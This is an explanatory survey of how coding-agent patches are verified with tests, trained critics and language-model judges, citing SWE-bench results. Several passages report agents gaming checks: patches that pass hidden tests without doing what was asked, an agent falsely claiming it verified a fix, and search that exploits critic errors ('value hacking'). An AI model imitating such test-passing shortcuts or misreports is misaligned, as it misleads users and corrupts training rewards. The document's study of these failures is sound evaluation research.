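# Combining Test Execution with Learned Critics to Verify Coding Agents

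## What is being verified, and with what signals?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching, reading and editing the files in a software project and for running commands. It takes a task in plain language, often a bug report, and returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A verifier then scores the patch for correctness. It may run tests on the patched code, or it may be a model that reads the patch, or the whole record of how the agent produced it, and gives a score without running anything. Hybrid verification uses both methods. Developers want these scores to pick the best of several attempts and to serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its high-scoring attempts more likely.

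### From bug report to verdict

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user opened a GitHub issue reporting that the function `kernS` crashed when given the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue consists of a few lines of code and the error message.

An agent handles an issue like this in a loop. The model writes an action, the system carries it out, and the output goes back to the model before it writes the next action. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) gives its agent a file editor, a search tool, a command line and a command for submitting its work. In a sample run from the paper, the agent explores the code, writes a script that reproduces the bug, edits the source, checks the fix and submits. The patch is the resulting change to the code. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output.

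The verdict comes from hidden tests, which the agent never sees. The pull request (a proposed change, with any accompanying tests) that repaired `kernS` added a test that the function returns the right expression for that same input. This is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Each task's hidden tests also include pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the developer's fix and catch damage elsewhere in the project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a patch resolves the issue only if both sets pass. The 2,438 training tasks in SWE-Gym have an average of 10 fail-to-pass tests and about 760 tests in all per task (Pan, Wang and colleagues, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2025).

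### SWE-bench Verified

The `kernS` issue comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Some of the tasks were nearly impossible because their tests required details missing from the issue. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped the 68.3% in which at least one developer found a serious fault. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks and became a standard benchmark for coding agents and for the verifiers that choose among their patches.

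OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had material faults in the tests or the task description. In a separate check, every frontier model tested could recite the official fix, or details of the task text, for some tasks. OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks and tags the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

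An absolute score on SWE-bench Verified from 2024 or 2025 is therefore mostly of historical interest. Comparisons between verifiers remain more useful, provided that each verifier chose from the same pool of patches, since an agent that has memorised some fixes improves the pool for all of them. Memorisation can still skew these comparisons, because a judge that has memorised the official fix has an advantage over a test run.

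### Hidden, regression and generated tests

Benchmarks grade coding agents with hidden tests, training pipelines turn the test results into rewards, and builders of critics use them to label trajectories as successes or failures. Task collections usually admit a task after checking that the official fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check shows that a patch can earn the reward, but does not establish whether every correct patch would earn it or whether only correct ones would.

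Regression tests are in the repository before the agent starts work, and anyone may run them on a candidate patch. They overlap with the hidden pass-to-pass tests, but the two sets can differ. Someone choosing a patch can see which tests pass on the old code, but needs the developer's fix to know which of those should still pass afterwards, because a correct fix sometimes changes behaviour that an old test checks for. Regression tests also pass on the buggy code, so a patch that changes nothing will pass them.

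Generated tests are meant to fill that gap. A model reads the issue and writes tests that a good patch should pass. Jain and colleagues trained a separate testing agent that looks through the repository and writes a script of ten tests. The agent works without the official fix, and its tests can be wrong. Many either do not reproduce the bug or fail even on the correct solution. A few are toxic, meaning they pass wrong patches and fail correct ones.

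A test written by a model can still count as a hidden test. When a code change came without tests, Jain and colleagues had a model that could see the official fix write some for their training environments. Those tests count as hidden tests because they serve as an answer key. In the context of choosing patches, "generated tests" means tests written by a model that has to guess what the answer should be.

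### What a critic or a judge reads

A critic is a model trained to score attempts. Pan and colleagues built one that reads the trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, then estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent solved the task. Papers call such a critic "execution-free" because it runs nothing itself, but the observations it reads include command output and error messages, along with the results of any tests the agent ran.

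In one SymPy task, an agent had to repair a function that checks maps between mathematical groups. Its own script ran the repaired function on two groups and printed a success message for each, and the agent wrote that it had verified the fix and handled the edge cases. The patch was wrong, but the critic that Jain and colleagues trained scored the attempt as correct. The passages that drew most of the critic's attention included both the agent's claims and the script's output. The critic therefore had evidence from execution, but it came from a script the agent had written, on cases the agent had picked. Adding test results to a critic's score gives more evidence about the program's behaviour, and the value of that evidence depends partly on how far the new tests go beyond what the agent already tried.

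A judge is a general language model that works from a prompt, with no special training for the task. Whoever writes the prompt decides what the judge reads. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave their judge the issue, a checklist of criteria and the final patch. They left out the trajectory, partly because an agent's reasoning can sway the verdict. A judge given only these inputs has no record of the agent's runs.

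### Choosing an attempt and rewarding one

When a verifier is used for selection, the agent first makes K attempts at one task, and the verifier then picks which patch to submit. The verifier can't use hidden tests, because nobody has written them yet for a new bug report. Fair experiments apply the same restriction. Raghavendra and colleagues, for example, let their verifiers inspect the code and the existing tests but withheld the hidden tests, the official fix and the project's later history. The remaining signals are regression tests, generated tests, critics and judges.

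In reinforcement learning, the hidden tests are usually available because developers build the training tasks around them. An attempt typically earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. Here, a critic supplements the tests. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* that this is useful because pass/fail results cannot rank two attempts that both passed or both failed, and because the tests may be unreliable.

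Scoring errors also have different effects in selection and training. In selection, a bad score does harm only if it ranks a wrong patch first, and the harm is limited to that task. In training, every score can change the model's behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how rewarding a wrong patch reinforces the behaviour that produced it, while giving a correct patch a zero penalises good work.

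### Measuring a verifier

Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of four tasks, and a critic scores all twelve. The numbers here are invented.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, correct | 0.70, wrong | 0.20, wrong |
| B | 0.90, correct | 0.85, correct | 0.30, wrong |
| C | 0.80, wrong | 0.60, correct | 0.10, wrong |
| D | 0.75, wrong | 0.40, wrong | 0.15, wrong |

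Pass@3 is the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt. Here, three of the four tasks have one, so Pass@3 is 75%. Best@3 is the share of tasks where the top-scored attempt is correct, so no selector can raise it above Pass@3. The critic scores a correct attempt highest in A and B, but in C it scores an incorrect attempt above the correct one, and D has no correct attempts. Best@3 is therefore 50%, compared with an average of 33% for picking attempts at random.

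A false positive is a wrong patch that a verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct patch that it rejects. Tests either pass or fail a patch, but a critic gives it a score, so we need a cut-off to decide which patches to accept. If scores above 0.65 count as acceptance, this critic makes three false positives (the wrong attempts at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70) and one false negative (the correct attempt at 0.60). Raising the cut-off to 0.82 removes the false positives but not the false negative.

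The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it doesn't require a cut-off. Four correct and eight wrong attempts make 32 pairs, and the correct attempt scores higher in 29 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.91. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

Calibration error measures how far the scores are from being accurate probabilities of correctness. It is usually calculated by grouping attempts into bands by score, finding the gap between each band's average score and the share of its attempts that were correct, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of attempts. With two bands split at 0.5, the seven attempts in the upper band have an average score of 0.79, but only 57% are correct. The five in the lower band have an average score of 0.23, and none are correct. The calibration error is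 about 0.23.

Best@K depends only on which attempt scores highest, so it can miss ranking errors among the rest. If the two lower scores in task B were swapped, giving the second correct attempt 0.30 and the wrong one 0.85, Best@3 would stay at 50%, but AUC would drop to 0.72, and a training run using these scores would favour a wrong patch over a correct one. Shum and colleagues found something similar with two real critics. As selectors they were almost equal, adding 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095 and one was three times better calibrated. Reinforcement learning with the better critic produced steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. Because the critics differed in both AUC and calibration, this comparison cannot show which mattered more. AUC also pools attempts across tasks, so recognising hard tasks can raise a critic's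 AUC without helping it choose among attempts at the same task.

Raghavendra and colleagues measured how much a selector could gain over random choice, using 16 attempts per task from one open model. Random choice scored 39.6% and a perfect selector scored 65.6%. The best verifier they tried reached 54.2%, achieving a little over half of the possible gain.

### Tests, scores and what the issue asked for

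Computing any of these measures requires knowing which attempts were correct. The invented table stipulates this, but real experiments determine it with the hidden tests. A published Best@K or AUC therefore measures how well a verifier agrees with those tests, which is separate from whether the patch does what the issue asked. Zhang and colleagues define a correct patch, without mentioning tests, as one that resolves the problem described in the task statement and breaks no existing behaviour.

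A patch's test result, its score from a critic or judge, and whether it does what was asked are three separate things. Tests can reject a patch that does what was asked or pass one that doesn't. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the issue reported that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a parameter called `copy`. OpenAI found that the hidden test required a deprecation warning in exact words that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. A patch that made the parameter work but lacked that warning would fail. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch to the data library pandas that passed every hidden test while ignoring one of the function's arguments. A low critic score for the pandas patch would be correct, but a benchmark would still count it as a mistake.

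Reward error is the gap between the reward an attempt receives and the one it deserves given what the task asked for. The pandas patch received 1 and deserved 0. The Qwen Team argues that every verifier is a proxy for what people intended, so researchers have to establish the deserved reward case by case. Zhang and colleagues confirmed a suspected false positive only if two language models labeled the patch incorrect and a script then gave the same output on the original code and the official fix but a different output on the patch. This method catches patches that break something that used to work but misses patches that fix only part of the problem, so their count of false positives is conservative.

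## How is a critic trained to score a trajectory without running the code?

A critic needs thousands of labelled attempts to train on, and deciding what reward each one deserves requires case-by-case checking. Most builders therefore use hidden tests to label the attempts. They run an agent on tasks that come with tests, record which attempts pass, and train a model to predict the result from the trajectory alone, so they need the tests only during training.

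### From test results to a score

Several later critics build on the recipe that Pan and colleagues developed for SWE-Gym. The team started with 1,318 successful trajectories. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 443 of them on SWE-Gym's tasks. The other 875 came from the agent whose work the critic would later score, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that the team had already fine-tuned on successes from the two stronger models. The team then randomly picked as many failures as successes from each source. GPT-4o and Claude produced about 11 failures for every success, so without this balancing, a critic could reach about 92% accuracy on their trajectories by always predicting failure.

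Each training example contains a trajectory, a question about whether the assistant resolved the user's request, and a YES or NO answer based on the hidden tests. The prompt also lists points to consider, such as whether the assistant handled edge cases and checked that its solution worked. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder to predict the answer.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To score a new trajectory, the system takes the logarithms of the probabilities of YES and NO, l_yes and l_no, and calculates:

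r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Suppose the critic gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO a probability of 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The logarithms are about −0.33 and −1.71. Exponentiating them recovers the probabilities, so the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The division excludes the other tokens, so the score depends only on the relative probabilities of YES and NO. Scoring an attempt takes far less compute than generating one because the critic reads the whole trajectory but writes only one token.

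On SWE-bench Verified, the fine-tuned agent solved 20.6% of tasks in one attempt. It solved 29.8% when the critic chose from eight attempts and 32.0% when it chose from 16. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 42.8% of tasks (Pass@16), so the critic achieved about half of the possible gain.

Pan and colleagues also trained critics for Moatless Tools, a system that moves the agent through fixed stages. These critics read the issue, the relevant code and the patch instead of a full trajectory. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, a 32-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of an agent of the same size from 19.7% to 26.3% when it ranked eight attempts at each task. With a 7-billion-parameter critic, the success rate stopped improving after four attempts, even when the critic ranked the larger agent's work.

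### What the training data needs

SWE-Gym's critic did best when trained on both the agent's own trajectories and those from GPT-4o and Claude, reaching a Best@8 of about 27%. Training on the agent's own trajectories alone gave a moderate improvement. With only the GPT-4o and Claude trajectories, the critic levelled off at around 22%, barely above a single attempt. A likely reason is that a critic has to recognise the mistakes of the agent it is scoring, and stronger models make different ones.

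Those runs used full fine-tuning, which updates all of the critic's weights. The 29.8% result came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Full fine-tuning reached 27.2% with the same number of attempts. Pan and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have reduced overfitting. But the LoRA run made at most two passes through the data and the full run up to five, so shorter training could also explain the difference.

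Shum and colleagues used the same YES/NO score for SWE-RM but trained on far more data. They collected over 400,000 trajectories from two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 on four sets of training tasks. About 100,000 were usable, since many of the others were unresolved, incomplete or full of faulty tool calls. They also dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because the tests might be too strict or the description too vague. They labeled trajectories with fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the bug but broke something else could still count as a success.

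Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 of these trajectories sometimes made worse selections as the number of attempts grew. A wrong attempt with an inflated score can outrank every correct one, and each extra attempt adds another chance of this. With more than 20,000 trajectories, extra attempts generally helped. Selection improved little beyond 25,000, but critics trained on more data still separated correct from wrong attempts more clearly. Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 training examples, about seven times what it was with 100,000.

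SWE-Gym's critic was trained on only 2,636 examples, yet its choices kept improving as the number of attempts to choose from rose to 16. Its task was easier, though, because the agent it scored had also produced two-thirds of its successful training examples.

The team then held the amount of data constant and varied the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8. The 2:1 ratio gave the best AUC and calibration for both agents tested. It was also the best for selection with the smaller agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, but a 1:4 ratio did slightly better with the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max (71.8% against 71.0%). Calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Max rose from 0.121 at 2:1 to 0.541 at 1:8. Some of this increase is to be expected, because a critic trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure, but Qwen3-Coder-Max solves about two-thirds of its tasks. The critic's scores therefore come out too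 low. Lowering every score leaves the ranking unchanged, which may be why selection varied by less than 2.5 points across the ratios.

Mixing data from different agents mattered less here than it had for SWE-Gym. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a mixed dataset gave a Best@32 of 59.6%, against 58.6% for the agent's own trajectories and 58.2% for Claude's. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, the agent's own trajectories gave the highest Best@32, 71.0% against 70.2% for the mixture. The mixture still gave the highest AUC for both agents.

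Trajectory length was a bigger problem. Earlier critics could read about 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the trajectories in Shum and colleagues' test fit that limit. A trajectory that doesn't fit gets no score, so the selector can't choose it even if the patch is correct. A window of 64,000 tokens covered 88.3% of trajectories, and one of 256,000 covered them all. Best@32 rose from 67.4% at 32,000 tokens to 74.4% at 256,000. Some of that rise may be noise, since the last doubling of the window added 1.4 points but covered only 0.5% more trajectories.

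### Critics against test-based selectors

Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with two earlier critics and two selectors that run generated tests. Each chose from 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified. One test-based selector came from Agentless, a 2024 system that writes tests to reproduce the bug and ranks patches by how many they pass. The other came from DeepSWE, a 2025 agent whose developers had improved on both the tests and the critic from R2E-Gym.

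| Selector | Solved, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Solved, Qwen3-Coder-Max | AUC (Max) | Calibration error (Max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% | – | – |
| Agentless tests | 52.6% | 65.0% | – | – |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6% | 67.6% | – | – |
| SWE-Gym critic | 51.2% | 65.4% | 0.752 | 0.283 |
| DeepSWE critic | 53.2% | 66.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% | 0.768 | 0.047 |

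For both agents, using SWE-Gym's critic to choose among 32 attempts gave slightly worse results than making a single attempt. The critic had learned from much weaker agents, and its 32,000-token window would have excluded many of the newer trajectories. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, selecting with either the Agentless tests or the DeepSWE critic also did worse than a single attempt.

SWE-RM gained 10.4 points with the smaller agent and 7.6 with the larger one. It also came first with a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B, where its picks solved 48.8% of tasks and the next best selector's solved 44.6%. It therefore beat both sets of generated tests without running any code. This doesn't settle whether reading a trajectory works better than running tests in general, because SWE-RM had about 100,000 training examples, and the tests came from older systems and may be much weaker than those that could be written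 now.

AUC barely reflects these differences. On Qwen3-Coder-Max, SWE-RM's AUC was only 0.016 higher than that of SWE-Gym's critic, but the share of tasks on which it chose a correct attempt was 9.2 percentage points higher. The DeepSWE critic had the lowest AUC of the three but still chose better than SWE-Gym's. This may be because AUC pools attempts across tasks. Calibration improved much more than AUC did, and SWE-RM's calibration error was a sixth of the SWE-Gym critic's.

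### Scoring every step

A critic can also estimate the chance of success after each action. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes one such critic for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Wang replaced the YES/NO answer with an output layer that predicts a number for each action. If the patch passes all the tests, the last action's training target is 1, and each earlier action's target is 0.99 times the target of the one after it. The target is about 0.61 for an action 50 steps before the end and 0.37 for one 100 steps before. If the patch fails any test, every action's target is 0.

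Wang argues that these targets help the model learn which actions contributed to the result. But each target depends only on the test result and the number of steps remaining, so a pointless action in a successful run gets almost the same target as the crucial edit next to it. The critic has to learn the difference from patterns across many runs. OpenHands improved from 60.6% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified when this critic chose among five attempts. That result measures how well the critic picks among finished attempts, but it doesn't test its scores for individual steps.

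*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) uses step scores to guide the agent while it works. The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment whose running state is hard to save and restore reliably. Since the agent can't reliably try an action and then undo it, the critic has to score actions before they are run. In this method, called one-step lookahead, the agent proposes several actions at each step, usually four in these experiments. For each one, the critic estimates the chance of eventual success if the agent takes that action and then continues as usual. The system runs only the action with the highest estimate.

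The team trained the critic on 80,000 trajectories, using targets that blend the test result with the critic's own estimates. This approach is called temporal-difference learning. Leaving out a discount for distance from the end, the version that worked best sets each target as follows:

target for this action = 0.3 × estimate for the next action + 0.7 × target for the next action

The last action's target is the test result. If an agent makes a good edit, runs some tests, and then overwrites the edit and fails, the target for overwriting the edit is 0. If the critic rates that action at 0.1, the target for running the tests is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.03. If it rates running the tests at 0.8, the target for the good edit is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.26. Wang's rule would have given the edit 0. The benefit depends on the critic's estimates being reasonable, because an error in one estimate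 also affects the targets for earlier actions.

On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, lookahead raised the success rate of a Qwen2.5-72B agent from 22.8% to 32.4%. Choosing among ten finished runs raised it to 37.6%, and doing both raised it to 44.1%. Lookahead also improved a GPT-4o agent from 22.0% to 29.2%, although the critic's training data included no GPT-4o trajectories. On the full benchmark, the Qwen agent reached 40.8% with eight proposals per step and 15 runs per task.

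Lookahead also raised the critic's average scores for runs that failed, which Zainullina and colleagues call value hacking. Picking the highest-scoring action favours bad actions that the critic overrates as well as good ones. Performance stopped improving at eight proposals per step. The team expects that a more robust critic would need repeated retraining on the misleading trajectories that the search finds. Scores also differed slightly between eventual successes and failures at the very start of a run, which suggests that they partly reflected how hard the task looked.

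More recent step-level critics use richer labels than the final test result. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model writes a weighted checklist for each issue, with items such as which files should be relevant and whether the agent keeps repeating useless checks. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) sampled alternative actions, ran each one to see what it did, and had GPT-5.6 score them. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on those scores. The trained model scores each action before the agent runs it, and the system asks for alternatives only when the score is low.

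With the MiniMax-M2.7 agent, that happened on 3.4% of steps. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, and the cost rose by 9%, not counting the cost of running the small model. Having the agent's own model choose among three complete attempts gave 75.9% at 3.5 times the original cost. These differences are small given the baseline's uncertainty of 1.4 points. The same small model without special training reached 76.9% at 20% extra cost, so training seems to have mainly reduced the number of unnecessary checks.

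### Learning from code that people keep

Developers who use a coding agent at work rarely have hidden tests for the tasks they give it. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on about 38,000 real conversations between users and OpenHands. They divided these into about 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent signals that it has finished.

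Their main measure of success is code survival, the share of the lines an agent wrote in a segment that remain in the final merged version. If the agent commits 50 added or changed lines in a segment and 40 remain at the merge, survival is 0.8. A simpler measure is whether the project accepted the pull request, but this gives every segment that contributed to it the same label, even if a later segment replaced its code. Only 4% of segments had a survival label, because labeling a segment requires tracing the agent's commits to a merged pull request.

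To make use of the other 96%, the team defined 24 features that a reader can identify from the conversation. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine cover the user's reaction, including corrections, frustration and requests to undo the work, and two cover infrastructure faults. OpenAI's o3 model labelled every segment without data on whether the code survived. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to predict these features for all segments and to predict success for the few that had an outcome label. The training data also included 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories.

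The team tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified with eight attempts per task, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. Selection can make a difference only on the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. On those tasks, the critic's Best@8 was 73.8%, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, the critic reached 77.8% and random choice 73.2%. This 4.6-point gain is easier to compare with other critics' results.

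A critic trained only on SWE-Gym trajectories scored 45.6% on the mixed tasks, well below random. Its AUC on real-world outcomes was 0.45 to 0.48, while the best critic reached 0.69. A critic trained on survival without the behavioural features scored 63.6% on the mixed tasks. It improved selection among Sonnet's attempts by 7.0 points but worsened selection among Opus's by 8.1 points. The version with the features improved selection for both, by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The features therefore seem to help a critic work across different agents.

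The method is sensitive to how the labels are defined. Best@8 was 73.8% when a segment counted as successful only if all of its code survived. Training the critic to predict the surviving fraction instead lowered Best@8 to 45.6%. Some behavioural features also had different effects in the two settings. Incomplete work lowered the chance of success by 21 points on SWE-bench but had almost no effect in the real-world data. Survival is a noisy label because people may keep imperfect code, or replace good code when their plans change.

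Wang and colleagues also used the critic to decide when to stop. The system makes up to eight attempts, one at a time, and accepts the first that scores above 0.5. On the mixed tasks, this beat random choice by 17.7 points with an average of 1.35 attempts, 83% fewer than running all eight. The critic trained only on SWE-Gym also gained 12.9 points under this rule, even though choosing the attempt it scored highest was worse than choosing at random. Some of the gain from early stopping may therefore have little to do with how well the critic ranks attempts.

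The critic is already in use. According to OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), it scores a trajectory in about a second or less, and users can turn on early stopping in the command-line tool.

### Training a critic to explain its verdict

The critics described so far return numbers. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained one that writes an analysis of the trajectory before answering YES or NO. They call it a generalist verifier because it explains its verdict. Its training data came from CoderForge-Preview, an open collection of 258,000 trajectories from a single agent model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

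Training had two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 read a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explained what made the difference. Hu and Chong turned each comparison into separate analyses of the two attempts, because the critic would see only one attempt at a time. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 10,390 of these examples. The second stage used reinforcement learning on a much larger set of examples without written analyses. The model wrote its own analysis and verdict, and received a reward of +1 if the verdict matched the test result and −1 if it didn't.

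On trajectories from issues kept out of training, accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after the first stage and to 78% after the second. Successes made up 66% of the test set, so a critic that always answered YES would have matched the first-stage result. The breakdown is more informative:

| Stage | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | under 1% |
| After fine-tuning on analyses | 67% | 62% |
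| After reinforcement learning | 85% | 64% |

The original model approved almost everything, and 9.6% of its responses contained no usable verdict. Fine-tuning made it better at identifying failed attempts, but also made it reject a third of the successful ones. After reinforcement learning, it accepted most of those successes, and its ability to identify failures barely changed. The final critic still accepts 36% of failed attempts. On the R2E-Gym tasks, its accuracy was 62%, below the 68% it would have achieved by always answering YES.

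Hu and Chong have not yet compared SWE-Critix with other critics or used it to choose among attempts. Choosing would require a way to rank attempts that all receive a YES. They also plan to check whether the written analyses are sound. Training does not guarantee this because the reinforcement-learning reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the test results, so the critic receives the full reward for a matching verdict even if its explanation is faulty.

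## How do language-model judges assess a patch without running it?

A language-model judge needs only a prompt, unlike a critic, which has to be trained on thousands of labelled attempts. In the simplest setup, a general model is given the issue and the patch and estimates how likely the patch is to be correct. Raghavendra and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and found that choosing patches by these estimates beat choosing at random by more than 10 points.

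A judge used this way can't look up the code that the patch calls, and it isn't required to check its assumptions before answering. It also tends to give several attempts the same score. Three methods published in 2026 are meant to fix these problems without training the judge.

### Writing a checklist first

Raghavendra and colleagues split the work between two models. The first is an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, which explores the repository for up to 30 turns and writes a checklist for the issue, called a rubric, without seeing any of the patches. The criteria fall into four groups: the location and scope of the edit, the issue's requirements, what the patch must leave alone (such as existing tests and dependencies), and how the code should behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 ("nice to have") to 3 ("must have").

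GPT-5 then reads the issue, the rubric and one patch, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With four criteria weighted 3, 3, 2 and 1, a patch that misses only one must-have (weight 3) scores 6/9, or 0.67.

In one task, Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, crashed when a user added a small inset plot to a figure and saved it with tight margins. The rubric has 22 criteria. One requires the patch to set `self.figure` inside a particular method before a particular call, and another requires the inset to keep its correct position and size. An agent submitted a patch that avoids the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. The patch passes the hidden tests, but Matplotlib no longer accounts for the inset when laying out the saved figure, which violates the criterion about position and size. The `self.figure` criterion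 is more doubtful, because a correct fix that works differently could fail it.

The team compared rubrics with other selectors on SWE-bench Verified, using the same 16 attempts per task from each of two agents:

| Selector | Solved, Qwen3-32B | Solved, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
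| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Asking the judge directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics beat the direct question by 3.5 and 4.0 points. The lead is modest, given the standard error of 2.2 points on the 54.2% figure, but it appears with both agents.

Part of the rubrics' advantage over the direct question comes from exploring the repository. When Sonnet wrote rubrics from the issue alone, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder, which left the rubrics slightly worse than the direct question for Qwen3-32B. The choice of rubric writer mattered more than the choice of grader. On the Qwen3-Coder attempts, rubrics from the strongest models gave about 54% and rubrics from Qwen3-32B about 43%, while changing the grader from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at high effort raised the result only from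 52.6% to 55.0%. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for writing and running tests.

Rubric scores on the Qwen3-32B attempts had an AUC of 0.886 against the hidden tests, apparently pooled across tasks. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) measured AUC within each task, which is closer to what choosing between patches requires. They scored 7,291 public patches from 15 systems, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the rubrics and GPT-5.4 to grade. They told Sonnet to avoid criteria that some correct patches would fail. The average AUC was 0.826 on the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches.

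Passing patches scored 0.84 on average and failing ones 0.51, but about 18% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch. One of these, for the astronomy library Astropy, scored 0.943 even though a badly indented line prevented the code from being imported. Running the code or checking its syntax would have exposed the error.

Gerek and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on chance. Grading a patch repeatedly against the same rubric changed its score very little, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed scores by about 0.11 on average and often reordered the patches, though the average AUC stayed between 0.82 and 0.84. A selector that uses a single rubric therefore depends partly on which criteria the writer included.

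Rubrics also separated good patches from bad ones less clearly for stronger agents. The gap between the average scores of passing and failing patches was 0.48 for the weakest of the 15 systems and 0.06 for the strongest. Li (2026) found in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that the error rates of judges that read only the patch also depend on which agent wrote it.

### Making the judge trace the code

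A rubric lists what the judge should look for, but the judge may still guess at what the code does. In one task from the web framework Django, a function had to return the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000. One agent wrote `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and another wrote `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. With Python's built-in `format`, both give "76" for the year 476. But the file being edited defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes. A judge reasoning freely treated `format` as the built-in function and rated the patches equivalent.

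In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) try to prevent such guesses with a template the judge must fill in before answering. The judge is an agent that can search and read the repository. It first states what each patch changes and what the tests check. For each test, it then traces the code path under each patch and predicts whether the test passes. Finally, it must either name a test whose outcome differs between the patches or explain why there is none. In the Django case, tracing the call led the agent to look up `format` and find the local definition.

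The agent had to predict whether two patches would get the same test results, which is narrower than deciding whether either patch does what the issue asked. It couldn't run the repository's code or tests, but it could read the hidden tests and run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves.

Ugare and Chandra built a deliberately hard set of 170 pairs of patches, which different agents had written for the same SWE-bench Verified bugs. In some pairs the patches looked alike but only one passed the tests, and in the rest both passed. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge. The pair counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

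| | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 pairs | 78.2% correct | 88.8% correct |
| 100 pairs with the same results | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| 70 pairs with different results | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average steps per pair | 10.1 | 28.2 |

The template cut the judge's errors from 37 to 19 but took 2.8 times as many steps. The judge made 15 fewer errors on pairs where both patches passed, because it less often reported differences that had no effect on the tests. It caught only three more of the 70 real differences.

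Missed differences are now the main source of error. Ugare and Chandra attribute roughly half of the remaining mistakes to them, though their percentages imply 12 of the 19. Typically, the agent had not followed every relevant code path or had overlooked one of a test's assertions. These errors are more worrying in a verifier because it would be treating a failing patch as equivalent to a passing one.

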